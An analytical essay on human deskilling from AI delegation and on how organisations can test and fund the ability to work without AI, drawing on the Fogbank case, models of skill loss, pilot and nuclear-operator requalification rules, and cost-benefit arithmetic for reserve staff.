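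The company coped, but conditions were favourable. It had chosen to make the change, so it had notice. The old software supplier still sold advice on fixed-asset accounting, and plenty of accountants elsewhere knew how to do the work. A company can rebuild a skill fairly easily if it can hire or pay someone who still has it.

### When the teachers retire

That option disappears once everyone who learned the job by hand has left. To see how the number of teachers affects recovery, suppose the benefits office needs 150 clerks, and each competent clerk can train two recruits in six weeks, after which the recruits can train others.

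| Competent clerks left | Clerks after each six-week round | Time to reach 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 150 | 6 weeks |
| 5 | 15, 45, 135, 405 | 24 weeks |
| 1 | 3, 9, 27, 81, 243 | 30 weeks |
| 0 | – | Unknown |

All of these offices miss the three-week limit, but the first three recover within months. Having one teacher instead of five adds only six weeks to the recovery. If no teacher is left, somebody has to work out the job again from old files and manuals, and nobody can say how long that will take.

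In real offices, the last few experts might be poor teachers or too busy deciding urgent claims to teach. But the example suggests that keeping a few people who can do a job and explain it may be worth far more than the work they could do in an emergency.

### Making Fogbank again

The US government once had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a material in the W76 nuclear warhead carried on American submarines. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and closed the factory in the 1990s, but needed more when the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) began to refurbish the warheads in 2000. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Only a small pilot plant was still standing.

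NNSA saw the danger and planned to build a new factory by March 2005, which would leave two years to relearn the process. Meanwhile, it would practise at the pilot plant. The factory opened about a year late, and NNSA paused the pilot work after 2003 because it moved the money to other warheads. When the work resumed, staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the material's quality.

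In March 2007 NNSA found problems with its final batches. An emergency effort by the laboratories and factories failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead slipped from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million:

- $22 million to solve the production problems;
- $23 million to develop a substitute material;
- $24 million to keep the assembly plant ready, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

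Lost knowledge explains only part of this trouble. GAO blames much of it on management, noting that the one-year delay in opening the factory almost exactly matched the one-year delay in the programme. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, argues that poor planning mattered at least as much as the lack of trained staff. However, the $69 million excludes the cost of building the factory, which NNSA needed before anyone could relearn the work at full scale.

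NNSA had considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could again. It had warned in its own review of an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong. A company that plans to "switch to manual" if its AI fails, because its staff used to do the work, is making the same assumption.

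People forgot how to make Fogbank because the work stopped, not because a machine took over, but full delegation to AI would also stop people doing the work. NNSA recovered the process eight years after the programme began. The Navy could wait, replacing ageing parts in its old warheads in the meantime, but a hospital or a power grid could not have.

### Learning from weaker mentors

Automation can change who teaches whom long before the last teacher retires. In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, Ide (2025) models an economy in which everyone works for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices do routine tasks for an expert and absorb that expert's tacit knowledge, the practical judgement that is hard to write down. In the next period, each novice is exactly as skilled as their mentor was.

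An expert's project consists of *N* routine tasks. Machines can do *I* of them, so the expert hires *N* − *I* novices for the rest. As long as this number is above one, the economy needs fewer mentors than it has experts, and only the best experts take novices. Each generation therefore copies its most skilled members and drops its least skilled. In the long run, output grows in each period by a factor of

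1 + *g* = (*N* − *I*)^*θ*

where *θ*, a number between 0 and 1, is larger when exceptionally skilled experts are more common.

Better automation raises *I*. Output jumps at once because machines do the newly automated tasks better than novices did. The most skilled experts also need fewer novices, so less skilled experts can work with the others and start their own projects. But those novices now learn from worse mentors and later become worse mentors themselves.

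In Ide's illustrative example, *N* is 2.7, *θ* is 0.5 and *I* rises from 1 to 1.5, so each expert takes 1.2 novices instead of 1.7. Output immediately rises by 68%. Growth then falls from about 30% a period to about 10%, and by the third period after the change, output is slightly below what it would have been without the new machines. The discount rate implies periods of about ten years.

Nobody loses a job in this example. If experts needed only one novice each, growth would eventually stop, and if they needed fewer than one, some novices would have no mentor.

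Novices would pay for a place with a better mentor, but they have no savings and can't borrow, because lenders can't repossess what someone has learned. They can offer only their labour, which automation makes less valuable. Experts therefore automate without counting what the lost training would have been worth to future generations.

The result can reverse if machines save experts so much time that they can run many more projects. The best experts may then take on more novices in total, and skills spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI points against this. One study he cites found that firms adopting it cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, while another found a 16% relative fall in early-career employment in the most exposed occupations. Other studies find gains for young workers or little effect on earnings, and none of this evidence yet shows whom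 the affected juniors learn from. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work, says in *The AI Deskilling Paradox* in Communications of the ACM that AI speeds up senior programmers but can deprive younger ones of the chance to work with them.

Ide's model is less alarming for the fallback test than it first appears. In the model, automation slows the spread of expertise, but no generation is less skilled than the one before as long as every novice has a mentor. The model also assumes that novices can do the automated tasks as well as they ever could without practice, which is the skill in doubt in the benefits office.

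### A model in which dependence becomes permanent

Park and colleagues build forgetting into their model and conclude that the loss can become practically irreversible. *H* is human capability, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and *D* is the share of tasks that people delegate. Two equations describe how they change over time:

*dH/dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

*dD/dt* = *γ*(*K* − *H*)(1 − *D*)*D* + *δD*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

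In the first equation, people learn at a rate *α*, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know something. The constant *ε*, set at 0.01, lets people who have lost all their competence start again through training. People forget at a rate *β*, in proportion to how much they delegate.

In the second equation, *K* is the AI's capability compared with a human expert's. Delegation grows when the AI is better than the people using it (*K* > *H*), and *γ* sets how strongly people respond to the difference. Social pressure also increases delegation, by an amount that depends on the average level of delegation *D̄* and a strength parameter *δ*.

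While *K* is below 1, the system has two stable states. In one, people keep full capability and delegate nothing (*H* = 1, *D* = 0). In the other, they delegate everything and have no capability left (*H* = 0, *D* = 1). Their starting point determines which state they approach. Once *K* reaches 1, only the dependent state remains stable.

The reported threshold near 0.85 comes from a simulation of 100 people with some random variation. Average capability stays above 0.80 for any AI with *K* below 0.80, but falls to 0.594 at *K* = 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90 and 0.045 at 0.95.

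Some of this depends on how Park and colleagues set up the simulation. They attribute the early collapse to chance, which pushes some people towards dependence before *K* reaches 1. But the simulated people also start with an average capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 is better than most of them from the first step, and they delegate more over time. A population that started at 0.95 might well have a higher threshold. The simulation also has a setting for the range of tasks the AI can do, which affects the threshold but appears in neither equation.

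The paper estimates *K* for real systems by dividing an AI's scores on four professional and academic tests by those of human experts. GPT-4 averaged 0.86 in March 2023, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.96 in April 2025. If the threshold were real and exams measured *K* well, many professions would have crossed it years ago. Park and colleagues accept that exams may overstate what AI can do at work and describe the threshold as a hypothesis, since nobody has yet observed one.

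### Four curves through four points

The paper estimates the forgetting rate *β* from four fields.

| Field | Figure treated as the loss of skill | Period | Estimated *β* |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17% lower exam scores than pupils without AI | 4 sessions | 0.047 per session |
| Colonoscopy | 21% relative fall in adenoma detection | 12 weeks | 0.020 per week |
| Navigation | About 30%, inferred from a correlation of −0.68 between GPS use and spatial memory | 36 months | 0.010 per month |
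| Aviation | 38% of pilots failed tasks | 240 months | 0.002 per month |

When people delegate everything (*D* = 1), the learning term is zero, and the first equation reduces to *H* = exp(−*βt*) if they start from full capability. Each field has only one value of *H*, measured at one time *t*, so *β* can be chosen to make the curve pass exactly through that point. The curve would fit equally well if the data were wrong. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these fits cannot test the equation. They take some encouragement from the same equation working in all four fields, but it would work in any field where people did worse after a while.

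Not all of the figures measure forgetting. The pupils in the chatbot group scored lower than other pupils, but they may have learned less rather than forgotten something they had known. The Polish doctors still did nearly half their examinations without AI, so they were far from full delegation.

The aviation figure treats the share of pilots who failed as a loss of average skill. This can greatly overstate the loss even if nearly all the pilots would once have passed, which is the condition under which Park and colleagues argue it is reasonable. For example, if ten pilots score 71, 72 and so on up to 80, and the pass mark is 70, all ten pass. If each later scores five points lower, four fail. The failure rate has gone from zero to 40%, while average skill has fallen by only about 7%. Using the failure rate instead of the fall in average skill makes the estimated forgetting rate more than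 seven times too high.

Because the learning term vanishes, the four fields provide no information about *α*, the rate at which people would recover. The paper's only estimate of *α* comes from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. The model fits 102 national mathematics results from 15 countries well (*R*² = 0.946), using the share of people online as its measure of delegation. But going online isn't the same as delegating mathematics, and each round of PISA tests different 15-year-olds, so changes between rounds can't show individuals forgetting what they knew. Park and colleagues say the analysis cannot establish cause.

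### One day a week without AI

Park and colleagues also simulate a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI, when *K* is 0.9.

| Required practice | Final capability |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

A rule of 20% practice, or one day in a five-day week, leaves people with less than a third of full capability, although the paper says it preserves most of it. That is 92% more than they would have without the rule, but people reach the paper's own resilience threshold of 0.5 only with 40% practice.

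The first equation shows what the right amount depends on. Suppose people practise for a share *p* of the time and delegate everything for the rest. If the two alternate often, capability settles at about

*H* = 1 − (*β*/*α*)(1 − *p*)/*p*

or close to zero if this is negative. If people learn a skill twenty times as fast as they forget it, practising 20% of the time preserves about 80% of it. The simulation uses a learning rate of 0.05 and a forgetting rate of 0.03. At those rates, people who delegated everything on the other days would lose nearly all their skill unless they practised more than 37.5% of the time. The simulated people do better than this, probably because they don't delegate everything on the other days.

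So the model gives no general reason to choose 20%. An employer would first have to find out how quickly its own staff learn and forget the job.

### How long recovery takes

The paper's most alarming claim is that a society that delegates to AI for a decade would need centuries of practice without it to recover. The paper bases this on a recovery time of around 1/(*αε*), which is 100/*α* when *ε* is 0.01, or 2,000 time units at the simulation's learning rate.

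The equation gives a much shorter time. When people delegate nothing (*D* = 0), it becomes

*dH/dt* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)

and the time to climb from zero to a capability of *H* is

*t* = ln[(*H* + *ε*) / (*ε*(1 − *H*))] / [*α*(1 + *ε*)]

For *H* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.01, this is about 4.6/*α*, or 92 time units. In this model people learn faster as they become more capable, much as the benefits office trained clerks faster once it had more teachers. The figure of 2,000 assumes instead that people keep learning at their slow initial rate.

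Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 units for the same *ε*, which is almost exactly what the equation produces if people start at *H* = 0.01 instead of zero. The paper also says that removing the AI does not restore capability once it has fallen far enough, but in the equation capability rises from any starting point when *D* = 0.

Under full delegation, people fall from full capability to 1% of it in 4.6/*β*. With the simulation's rates, that is about 153 time units, which is longer than they would take to regain half of full capability. If the loss took a decade, regaining half would take about six years. The rates from the PISA analysis, if they are annual as the data suggest, imply a recovery of about 350 years, but they also imply that people would lose only 4% of their skill in a decade of full delegation.

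Six years is still far too long for the fallback test, and real recoveries may take longer because the equation has no term for a demolished factory, lost records or the retirement of the last teacher, except insofar as *ε* covers them.

In this model, lasting loss comes mainly from continued delegation. People who have lost a skill keep using an AI that is better than they are, so they never get the practice they need. Taking the AI away for a while helps only if they become good enough to stop depending on it. With an AI at *K* = 0.9, people starting from zero would have to work without it for about 135 time units to match it. If it came back sooner, they would delegate more and begin to forget again. If the AI were as good as people could ever become, they would go back to it however long they had practised, unless a rule or their own choice stopped them.

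## Drills and rules that check whether people can take over

US regulators require airline pilots and nuclear operators to show, at set intervals, that they can handle situations they rarely meet in ordinary work. An office that relies on AI could test itself in a similar way with a manual-reversion drill, in which staff do the work without the AI.

### A drill in the benefits office

The invented benefits office's whole plan depends on the assumption that each clerk can decide 20 claims a day unaided. Suppose the office has now hired the 30 clerks it lacked. At that rate, its 150 clerks should be able to decide the minimum of 3,000 claims a day, and a drill would show whether they can.

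The office begins by choosing where the function starts and ends. Here it should run from the raw application to the payment order.

Managers then write down that staff pass if, within three weeks, they reach 3,000 decisions a day with no more than 2% wrong. They need to do this before the drill, because a manager who has just watched tired staff decide 2,700 claims will be tempted to call that enough. They also agree when to stop the drill to protect claimants, and they count a drill stopped for that reason as a fail.

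Next, technicians cut off the clerks' access to the AI, including any part that ranks cases or fills in forms, and block other chatbots they might use. The AI can keep deciding the same claims without showing clerks the results, so a supervisor can step in if a clerk is about to refuse someone in urgent need. Clerks who know about this may worry less about mistakes than they would in a real outage.

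It helps to time separately how long it takes for somebody to notice the problem, for a person with authority to order manual working, and for clerks to issue sound decisions. If the office loses two days because nobody could reach the manager, appointing a deputy would help more than a training course.

To count errors, experienced reviewers decide a random sample of the claims again without seeing the clerks' answers. The sample has to be fairly large, because if reviewers check 50 decisions and find no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. They would need 149 decisions without a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%.

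A one-day drill may measure the clerks at their best, so a drill has to last long enough for tiredness and backlog to show. If each clerk's output falls from 20 claims a day to 18 in the second week, the office decides only 2,700 urgent claims a day, 300 fewer than it receives. After ten working days at that rate, 3,000 urgent claims are waiting.

Using 15 clerks and a tenth of the claims would be cheaper and safer for claimants, but it can miss shortages that appear only at full scale. For example, it would not reveal that the office has only 100 working terminals, the kind of shortage that limited NATS.

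The drill also includes turning the AI back on. Clerks have to enter their decisions into the records, and somebody has to check the AI's output before the office relies on it again. In *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, an article for the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, Leach (2026) recommends measuring both the time to get the service running and the time to restore "validated output". The two can differ a good deal. NATS needed more than three and a half hours after its program restarted to lift the last flight restriction.

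### Tabletop, simulator and live drills

| | Tabletop | Simulator | Live drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people do | Talk through an imagined failure | Do the work on a copy of the system | Do the real work with the automation off |
| What it can reveal | Unclear authority, forgotten dependencies, two departments counting on the same staff | Skill, speed, errors and responses to dangerous or hidden faults | Real capacity, missing equipment, backlog, effects on other organisations |
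| What it misses | Whether anyone can do the work | Faults nobody programmed, shortages outside the simulated room | Failures too dangerous to stage |

Tabletop exercises suit people whose job in a crisis is to make decisions. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing Cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. A session like this might show that two ministries each expect the other to take charge, but it can't show whether a clerk could decide a claim without AI.

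Instructors can stage an engine fire in a simulator as often as they like and give every crew the same one, so the results are comparable. Aircraft and reactor simulators are elaborate machines, but a claims office can make a decent substitute from old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows.

Only a live drill tests the actual telephones, records and staffing, but it puts the public at some risk. Aviation regulators disagree about how much risk is worth taking.

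### Airline pilots

The binding US rule is in *Pilots*, a page of eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Every 24 months, airline pilots must satisfactorily complete exercises in a high-grade flight simulator. They fly by hand at low speed, with unreliable airspeed readings, and through a departure and an arrival on instruments. They also recover from a full stall and from an upset (an unintended extreme attitude or speed). Every 36 months, they practise recovering from a bounced landing. The government adopted the rule in 2013, four years after the crew of Air France Flight 447 faced false airspeed readings and a stall.

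Two years is a long interval, given that the beginners at Delft lost hand-control skill within two months. Airline pilots get other checks and some practice in between, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) notes that they usually hand-fly only the takeoff and landing.

The FAA's advice goes further than the rule. FAA's *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017) urged airlines to let pilots hand-fly whole departures and arrivals on ordinary flights, and at times the entire flight. FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is longer and does not have the force of law, repeats this and adds that pilots must be able to fly without automated systems at any time, for a whole flight if necessary.

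In its 2022 guidance, the FAA warns that many of the exercises pilots must fly by hand are familiar and repetitive, and may not measure skill outside those exercises. Its example is the hand-flown approach on one engine. Ebbatson used a similar task, so his pilots may have been less capable at other tasks. The FAA suggests something less rehearsed, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out with no flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from controllers.

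The FAA also objects to ending exercises too soon. An instructor might simulate a runaway trim motor, which pushes the nose steadily up or down, and stop once the pilots have the aircraft stable. The FAA wants them to go on to diagnose the fault, run the checklists, talk to controllers and land. Similarly, a pilot who flies only the last few miles of an approach, with the aircraft already set up for landing, shows physical control but little of the planning. Most of the pilots in the 747 experiment went wrong in that planning.

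The FAA advises airlines against setting practice quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. It also asks airlines to look after pilots who may get little time at the controls because they fly long routes with spare crew.

Its European counterpart, EASA, is more cautious about practising with passengers aboard. EASA's *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) encourages hand flying, but calls for careful assessment of when pilots may do it in commercial service and for airlines to monitor their flight data for growing deviations. European airlines' policies range from using full automation except during takeoff and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain height, so two pilots with the same licence can have had very different amounts of practice.

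### Nuclear operators

American reactor operators must take an operating test every year and a full written examination as part of a requalification programme that lasts no more than 24 months (FindLaw). The operating test includes a walk through the plant and a session in a simulator, or in the plant itself if the regulator approves. Operators must also show that they can work as part of a control-room team (eCFR). The rules have included simulator training and testing since 1987 (Federal Register, 1994).

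According to the eCFR, operators must pass the examination to renew their licences. Few other fallback checks have such a serious consequence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also expects companies that write their own examinations to keep them secure and limit how predictable the questions are.

The test examines whether operators can run the plant safely in general. An operator could pass without losing the particular computer system whose loss a fallback plan covers, so it is still not quite a withdrawal test. Adapting it for AI would mean specifying which aids the examiner takes away.

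### Hospitals

When a hospital's electronic records go down, nurses and doctors write orders on paper, work from printed medication lists and carry test results between departments by hand. When the system is back, staff copy everything into it. Younger nurses may never have worked this way.

Federal rules require American hospitals that treat Medicare patients to run two emergency exercises a year. One must normally be full-scale, while the other may be a tabletop exercise. But the exercises can simulate a flood or a bus crash, so a hospital could comply for years without anyone practicing work on paper. Health-privacy law separately requires a plan for continuing critical processes in an emergency. Testing that plan is "addressable", meaning that a hospital must either do it or document why it would not be reasonable. The government's safety guides for electronic records suggest unannounced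 downtime drills at least once a year. These would be a much better test of whether staff can work without the electronic system, but the guides are not binding.

### British financial firms

Since March 2025, British banks, insurers and other large financial firms have had to keep disruption to their important services within set limits, called impact tolerances. They must identify the people, technology and suppliers behind each service and test the service against severe but plausible disruption. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) requires a new test after a material change to the business, after improvements that followed an earlier test, and otherwise "on a regular basis", with no fixed interval. Firms may test on paper, by simulation or on live systems, so a firm can comply without anyone doing the work by hand.

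The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, also expects firms that outsource an important function to have an exit plan. The plan should cover both an orderly departure and a "stressed exit", such as the supplier's sudden collapse, and firms should test it as far as possible. The firm may take the work back or move it to another supplier.

*The FCA's approach to AI*, a guide by the accountancy firm Buzzacott, notes that the operational-resilience and outsourcing rules both apply when firms use AI. A bank that lost its AI model could satisfy these rules by switching to a competing model within the tolerance, without testing its staff.

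### Navigating by the stars

The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in 2006 and resumed in 2015, largely because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites that ships rely on. A navigator uses a sextant to measure the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star. With the exact time and a book of tables, the navigator can turn that angle into a line on the chart and know that the ship is somewhere on it. Two or more such lines cross at the ship's position, which is usually accurate to within a mile or two. This is good enough to cross an ocean but not to enter a harbour in fog, so whether a navigator passes a fallback test depends on which of these tasks counts as minimum service.

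Bringing the skill back was fairly easy. Many serving officers had learned it before 2006, and merchant-ship officers had never stopped learning it.

Classes alone don't show that a crew could cross an ocean this way. To test that, a captain could cover the satellite display for a week, have the navigators plot each position from the sky, and then compare their chart with the satellite log. The satellite receiver would keep running, as the AI does in the benefits-office drill, to provide a backup and a record for checking the navigators' positions.

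### Announced dates, chosen crews, familiar failures

When people know the date of a drill, they can reread the manual, managers can cancel leave, and the one engineer who understands the backup can stay near the phone. But an unannounced drill can be dangerous if staff mistake it for a real emergency. One compromise is to announce a period of several weeks and pick a day within it at random.

Managers who want a good result may also pick their best crew. In an office where newcomers learned the job with AI, a drill that tests only veterans will miss never-skilling among the newcomers. Drawing names by lot from every shift avoids this. If the tester wants to know the worst case, testing the night shift with the fewest veterans is better than testing an average one.

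Drills that use familiar failures may not show whether people can handle unexpected ones. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's courses did no better than the others on any of the three faults that Casner and colleagues introduced. Only seven of the 16 pilots had such practice, so the comparison could have missed a modest benefit. But an earlier experiment, reported in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), supports the same conclusion. It gave airline pilots stalls, wind shear and engine failures in a simulator. The pilots responded correctly and similarly when these events came in the form they knew from training, but their responses were less often appropriate and varied widely when the events came unexpectedly.

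A benefits office that always rehearses a total AI outage has the same weakness. It could also run one drill in which the AI stays online but wrongly refuses a certain kind of claim, and another in which the case records disappear along with the AI. The FAA recommends that airlines take scenarios from their own safety data, and this would work equally well with an office's past incidents and near misses.

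### What ten successful drills prove

Suppose the operators in a control room run ten drills and succeed every time. If their chance of failing each drill were 26%, they would still succeed in all ten with a probability of 0.74¹⁰, or about 0.05. So ten successes rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 26%.

After *n* drills without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is

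1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Drills, all successful | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

At one drill a year, a control room would need 59 years to get the limit down to 5%, and by then it would have different staff and a different AI. An airline can reach 5% quickly by testing 59 crews, but that limit applies to a randomly chosen crew, and a particular crew may fail much more often.

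Testers can learn more from a few drills if they record how well people performed and not only whether they passed. With a 30-minute limit, ten takeovers that each took 10 to 14 minutes are far more reassuring than ten that each took 27 to 29, although both sets count as ten passes.

The calculation also assumes that drills resemble real withdrawals, and more drills won't help if they don't. For example, a control room's staff might fail to take over 5% of the time in working hours, when its best people are there, and 50% of the time otherwise. Ten drills held in working hours would have about a 60% chance of all succeeding. But working hours cover only 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the staff would fail about 39% of the time if withdrawals came at random moments.

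### Exercises with AI

The available figures on AI mostly concern whether organisations can switch it off. ISACA, an international association of IT auditors and security specialists, surveyed 681 professionals in Europe in February 2026. Of these, 59% did not know how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident, and 21% said it could do so within half an hour. In ISACA's worldwide poll of more than 3,400 people, 56% did not know (*Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*). Only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly (ISACA, *The AI security gap*).

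These answers come from individuals, whose colleagues may know what they don't. Better answers also wouldn't have shown that anyone could work without the AI. A company may be able to cut off its claims system in a minute but have nobody left who can decide a claim. The reverse is also possible, as when a hospital has capable staff but no way to switch off an AI built into a supplier's software.

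Stopping the AI can be the slower part of handing work back to people. Several heads of security told Leach that when they tested a "kill switch", some AI services did not stop at once, and staff had to isolate them step by step. If the AI is doing harm in the meantime, those minutes or hours use up part of the tolerable interruption before people have begun to take over.

Some organisations have started to rehearse disruption involving AI. The Business Resilience Council of the Global Resilience Federation, which helps companies share information about threats, scheduled a three-hour online tabletop exercise called "AI Interrupted" for April 2, 2026. Participants would test their plans and decisions against an AI-driven disruption and look for AI dependencies and gaps in oversight, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's announcement, *AI Interrupted* (2026). Finding dependencies is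 a sensible start, since a company can't rehearse losing an AI system it doesn't know it uses. But a three-hour discussion can't test whether staff could keep a service going for the 72 hours envisaged in the AI-safety proposal. Leach recommends a harder exercise that combines unnoticed wrong answers from a model, trouble at its provider and a decision to suspend the model.

British financial regulators are also adding AI to their exercises. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's 2027 operational resilience stress test will include a scenario on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The scenario concerns the cyberattacks and disruption that these models might cause, so a bank could use its own AI throughout its response. An industry-wide simulation in October 2026 came closer to testing the loss of AI, because it involved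 disruption at a global cloud provider, and a firm that loses its cloud may lose the AI models that run there. As Business Quarter describes them, neither exercise requires staff to work without AI.

The FCA said again in June 2026 that it does not intend to write AI-specific rules, according to Buzzacott's *AI in asset management*. It may not need to, because firms already have to test their important services against severe disruption. The FCA could ask them to include a scenario in which every AI model is unavailable and no substitute is allowed.

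## What it costs to keep people able to take over

Regulators can require an organisation to show that its people could take over from the AI, but the organisation still has to pay for those people through the years when the AI works. *Shadow capacity* is the people, equipment and records it keeps mainly for such a takeover. Whether this capacity is worth the price depends on how likely the AI is to be withdrawn and how much harm people could then prevent.

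### Who pays

Shadow capacity has four main costs:

- wages for people the organisation would not otherwise employ;
- training, including the hours people spend on practice and drills;
- equipment and records that people can use without the AI, such as spare terminals and an up-to-date copy of the case files;
- output or quality lost when people do work that the AI does better.

The organisation's accounts include spending on wages, training and equipment, but they may leave out lost quality because it often affects somebody else. A doctor who examines some patients without AI to stay in practice may miss growths that the AI would have marked. In the Polish colonoscopy study, after AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in about three fewer patients per hundred when they worked without it than when they used it. If the AI caused that whole difference, about three in every hundred patients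 examined for practice would go home with a growth that the doctor would have found with AI.

A hospital might avoid much of this harm by hiding the AI's marks until the doctor has finished inspecting a stretch of bowel. The doctor would still search unaided, though perhaps less carefully if they knew the AI would check afterward.

Practice also leads to more wrong decisions in the invented benefits office. Suppose each of 150 clerks decides 20 claims a week by hand for practice, and clerks get 2% of claims wrong while the AI gets 1% wrong. The clerks decide 3,000 claims a week, so 30 more claimants a week get a wrong decision, or about 1,500 a year.

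### The break-even rule

Deciding whether to keep a reserve is like deciding whether to buy insurance. Let *C* be the yearly cost of the capacity, *p* the probability of a withdrawal in any one year and *L* the loss that the capacity would avert. The capacity is worth keeping if

*C* < *p* × *L*

so the break-even probability is *C*/*L*.

The benefits office was 30 clerks short of the number it needed to provide minimum service. Hiring them at $60,000 each would cost $1.8 million a year. If a failed fallback would cost $100 million, counting the harm to claimants, hiring them is worth the cost once the yearly probability that the AI is withdrawn exceeds 1.8%, or about once in 56 years.

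The probability in this rule should cover only withdrawals that outlast the tolerable interruption, which is three weeks in this office. An outage as long as Anthropic's 19-day withdrawal would have ended two days before that limit, so the extra clerks would have averted little serious harm. Likewise, the loss should include only the harm the clerks would prevent. If they have a 60% chance of coping, they avert an expected $60 million, and the break-even probability rises to 3%.

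Training, drills and terminals add to the cost of wages. If they come to $700,000 a year, the break-even probability rises from 1.8% to 2.5%. The calculation so far also leaves out the wages of the office's other 120 clerks, because the office already employs them. If the AI takes over the rest of their work too, the office is paying all 150 clerks as a reserve. That costs $9 million a year, five times the wages of the 30 clerks counted so far, and the break-even probability becomes 9%.

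The rule also helps explain why the panel that reviewed the 2023 NATS failure did not ask for full manual cover, which NATS priced at £10.75 million a year. If such a failure happened once in twenty years, the extra staff would have to prevent £215 million of harm each time to justify their cost.

### When the probability is unknown or the loss is permanent

Nobody has a record of AI withdrawals long enough to estimate *p*. Even after an AI system has run for ten years without a long withdrawal, the yearly probability of one could be as high as 26%, by the same calculation used for ten successful drills. The office would need 165 years without a long withdrawal to show, with 95% confidence, that the probability is below 1.8%.

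Managers can instead calculate the break-even probability and then judge whether the real one seems higher. A break-even probability of 1.8% a year means about a 30% chance that the office has at least one long withdrawal in twenty years. A manager who thinks the chance is clearly greater than that should keep the clerks, even without a precise estimate.

The answer also depends heavily on the size of the loss.

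| Loss that the 30 clerks would avert | Break-even probability per year | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 9% | 11 years |
| $100 million | 1.8% | 56 years |
| $1 billion | 0.18% | 560 years |
| $10 billion | 0.018% | 5,600 years |

Very large losses make the rule less useful, because nobody can tell a probability of 0.018% from one ten times smaller. If the loss is permanent and people can't agree on any price for it, the rule could justify almost any expense. An organisation might then do better to set a maximum acceptable risk of such a failure and look for the cheapest arrangement that stays within it.

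Getting rid of the reserve can also be irreversible, which is a reason to delay. Suppose that 30 experts, who also cost $1.8 million a year, are the last people able to do some job and nobody could replace them. The loss they would avert is again $100 million. Their managers think there is an 80% chance that the yearly probability of withdrawal is 0.5%, and a 20% chance that it is 5%. The average is 1.4%, so the experts avert an expected $1.4 million a year, $400,000 less than they cost, and under the simple rule their managers should dismiss them.

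But suppose the managers expect to learn the true probability within a year. Keeping the experts until then costs $400,000 on average. If the probability turns out to be 5%, the experts are worth $3.2 million a year more than they cost, and a 20% chance of keeping that benefit is worth $640,000 for every later year, so the managers should wait. The benefits office has much less reason to wait, because its other 120 clerks could train 30 more in six weeks.

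### Keeping submarine designers between submarines

The best-documented estimates of the cost of keeping an idle skill come from shipbuilding. In 2007, for the first time since it began building nuclear submarines, the US Navy had no new one to design, and it expected the gap to last for years. In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), RAND, a research organisation, asked whether the two shipyards that design these submarines should keep spare designers or let them go and rebuild the workforce later.

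RAND simulated hiring, training, departures and productivity at each shipyard. It assumed a new design would start in 2014, take 15 years and need about 35 million hours of work. The table shows how many people it would be cheapest to keep if one shipyard did the whole job.

| | Electric Boat | Newport News |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and engineers to keep | 800 | 1,050 |
| Cost of the extra staff during the gap | $600 million | $900 million |
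| Gap and new design together, if the yard keeps them | $3.5 billion | $3.7 billion |
| New design, if the yard rebuilds later | $3.9 billion | $5.8 billion |
| Saving from keeping them | 10% | 36% |
| Delay if the yard rebuilds later | About 3 years | About 7 years |

At Electric Boat, other design work would have occupied at least 400 of these 800 people. Each person kept beyond the 800 would have cost more than they saved, and above about 1,400, Electric Boat would have done better to keep nobody extra. Newport News had more to gain because its work on a new aircraft carrier was due to end around 2015, which would have left it with fewer experienced people to rebuild from. The two yards also differed in how fast they could hire and how productive new staff were.

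These savings are model estimates, and they rest partly on RAND's assumption, based on four earlier submarine programmes, that each 1% of delay adds 1% to the cost of the design. A three-year delay to a 15-year project therefore adds 20% automatically. The estimates also leave out any cost to the Navy of receiving its submarine several years late.

The bigger difference from an AI fallback is that the Navy knew it would need designers again. By RAND's figures, spending $600 million at Electric Boat during the gap lowers the later cost of the design from $3.9 billion to $2.9 billion, so it pays only if the Navy is at least 60% sure of ordering the submarine. At Newport News, $900 million saves about $3 billion, so the Navy need be only 30% sure. An office that keeps clerks in case of a rare outage can't count on needing them, so the loss they would prevent has to be many times their cost.

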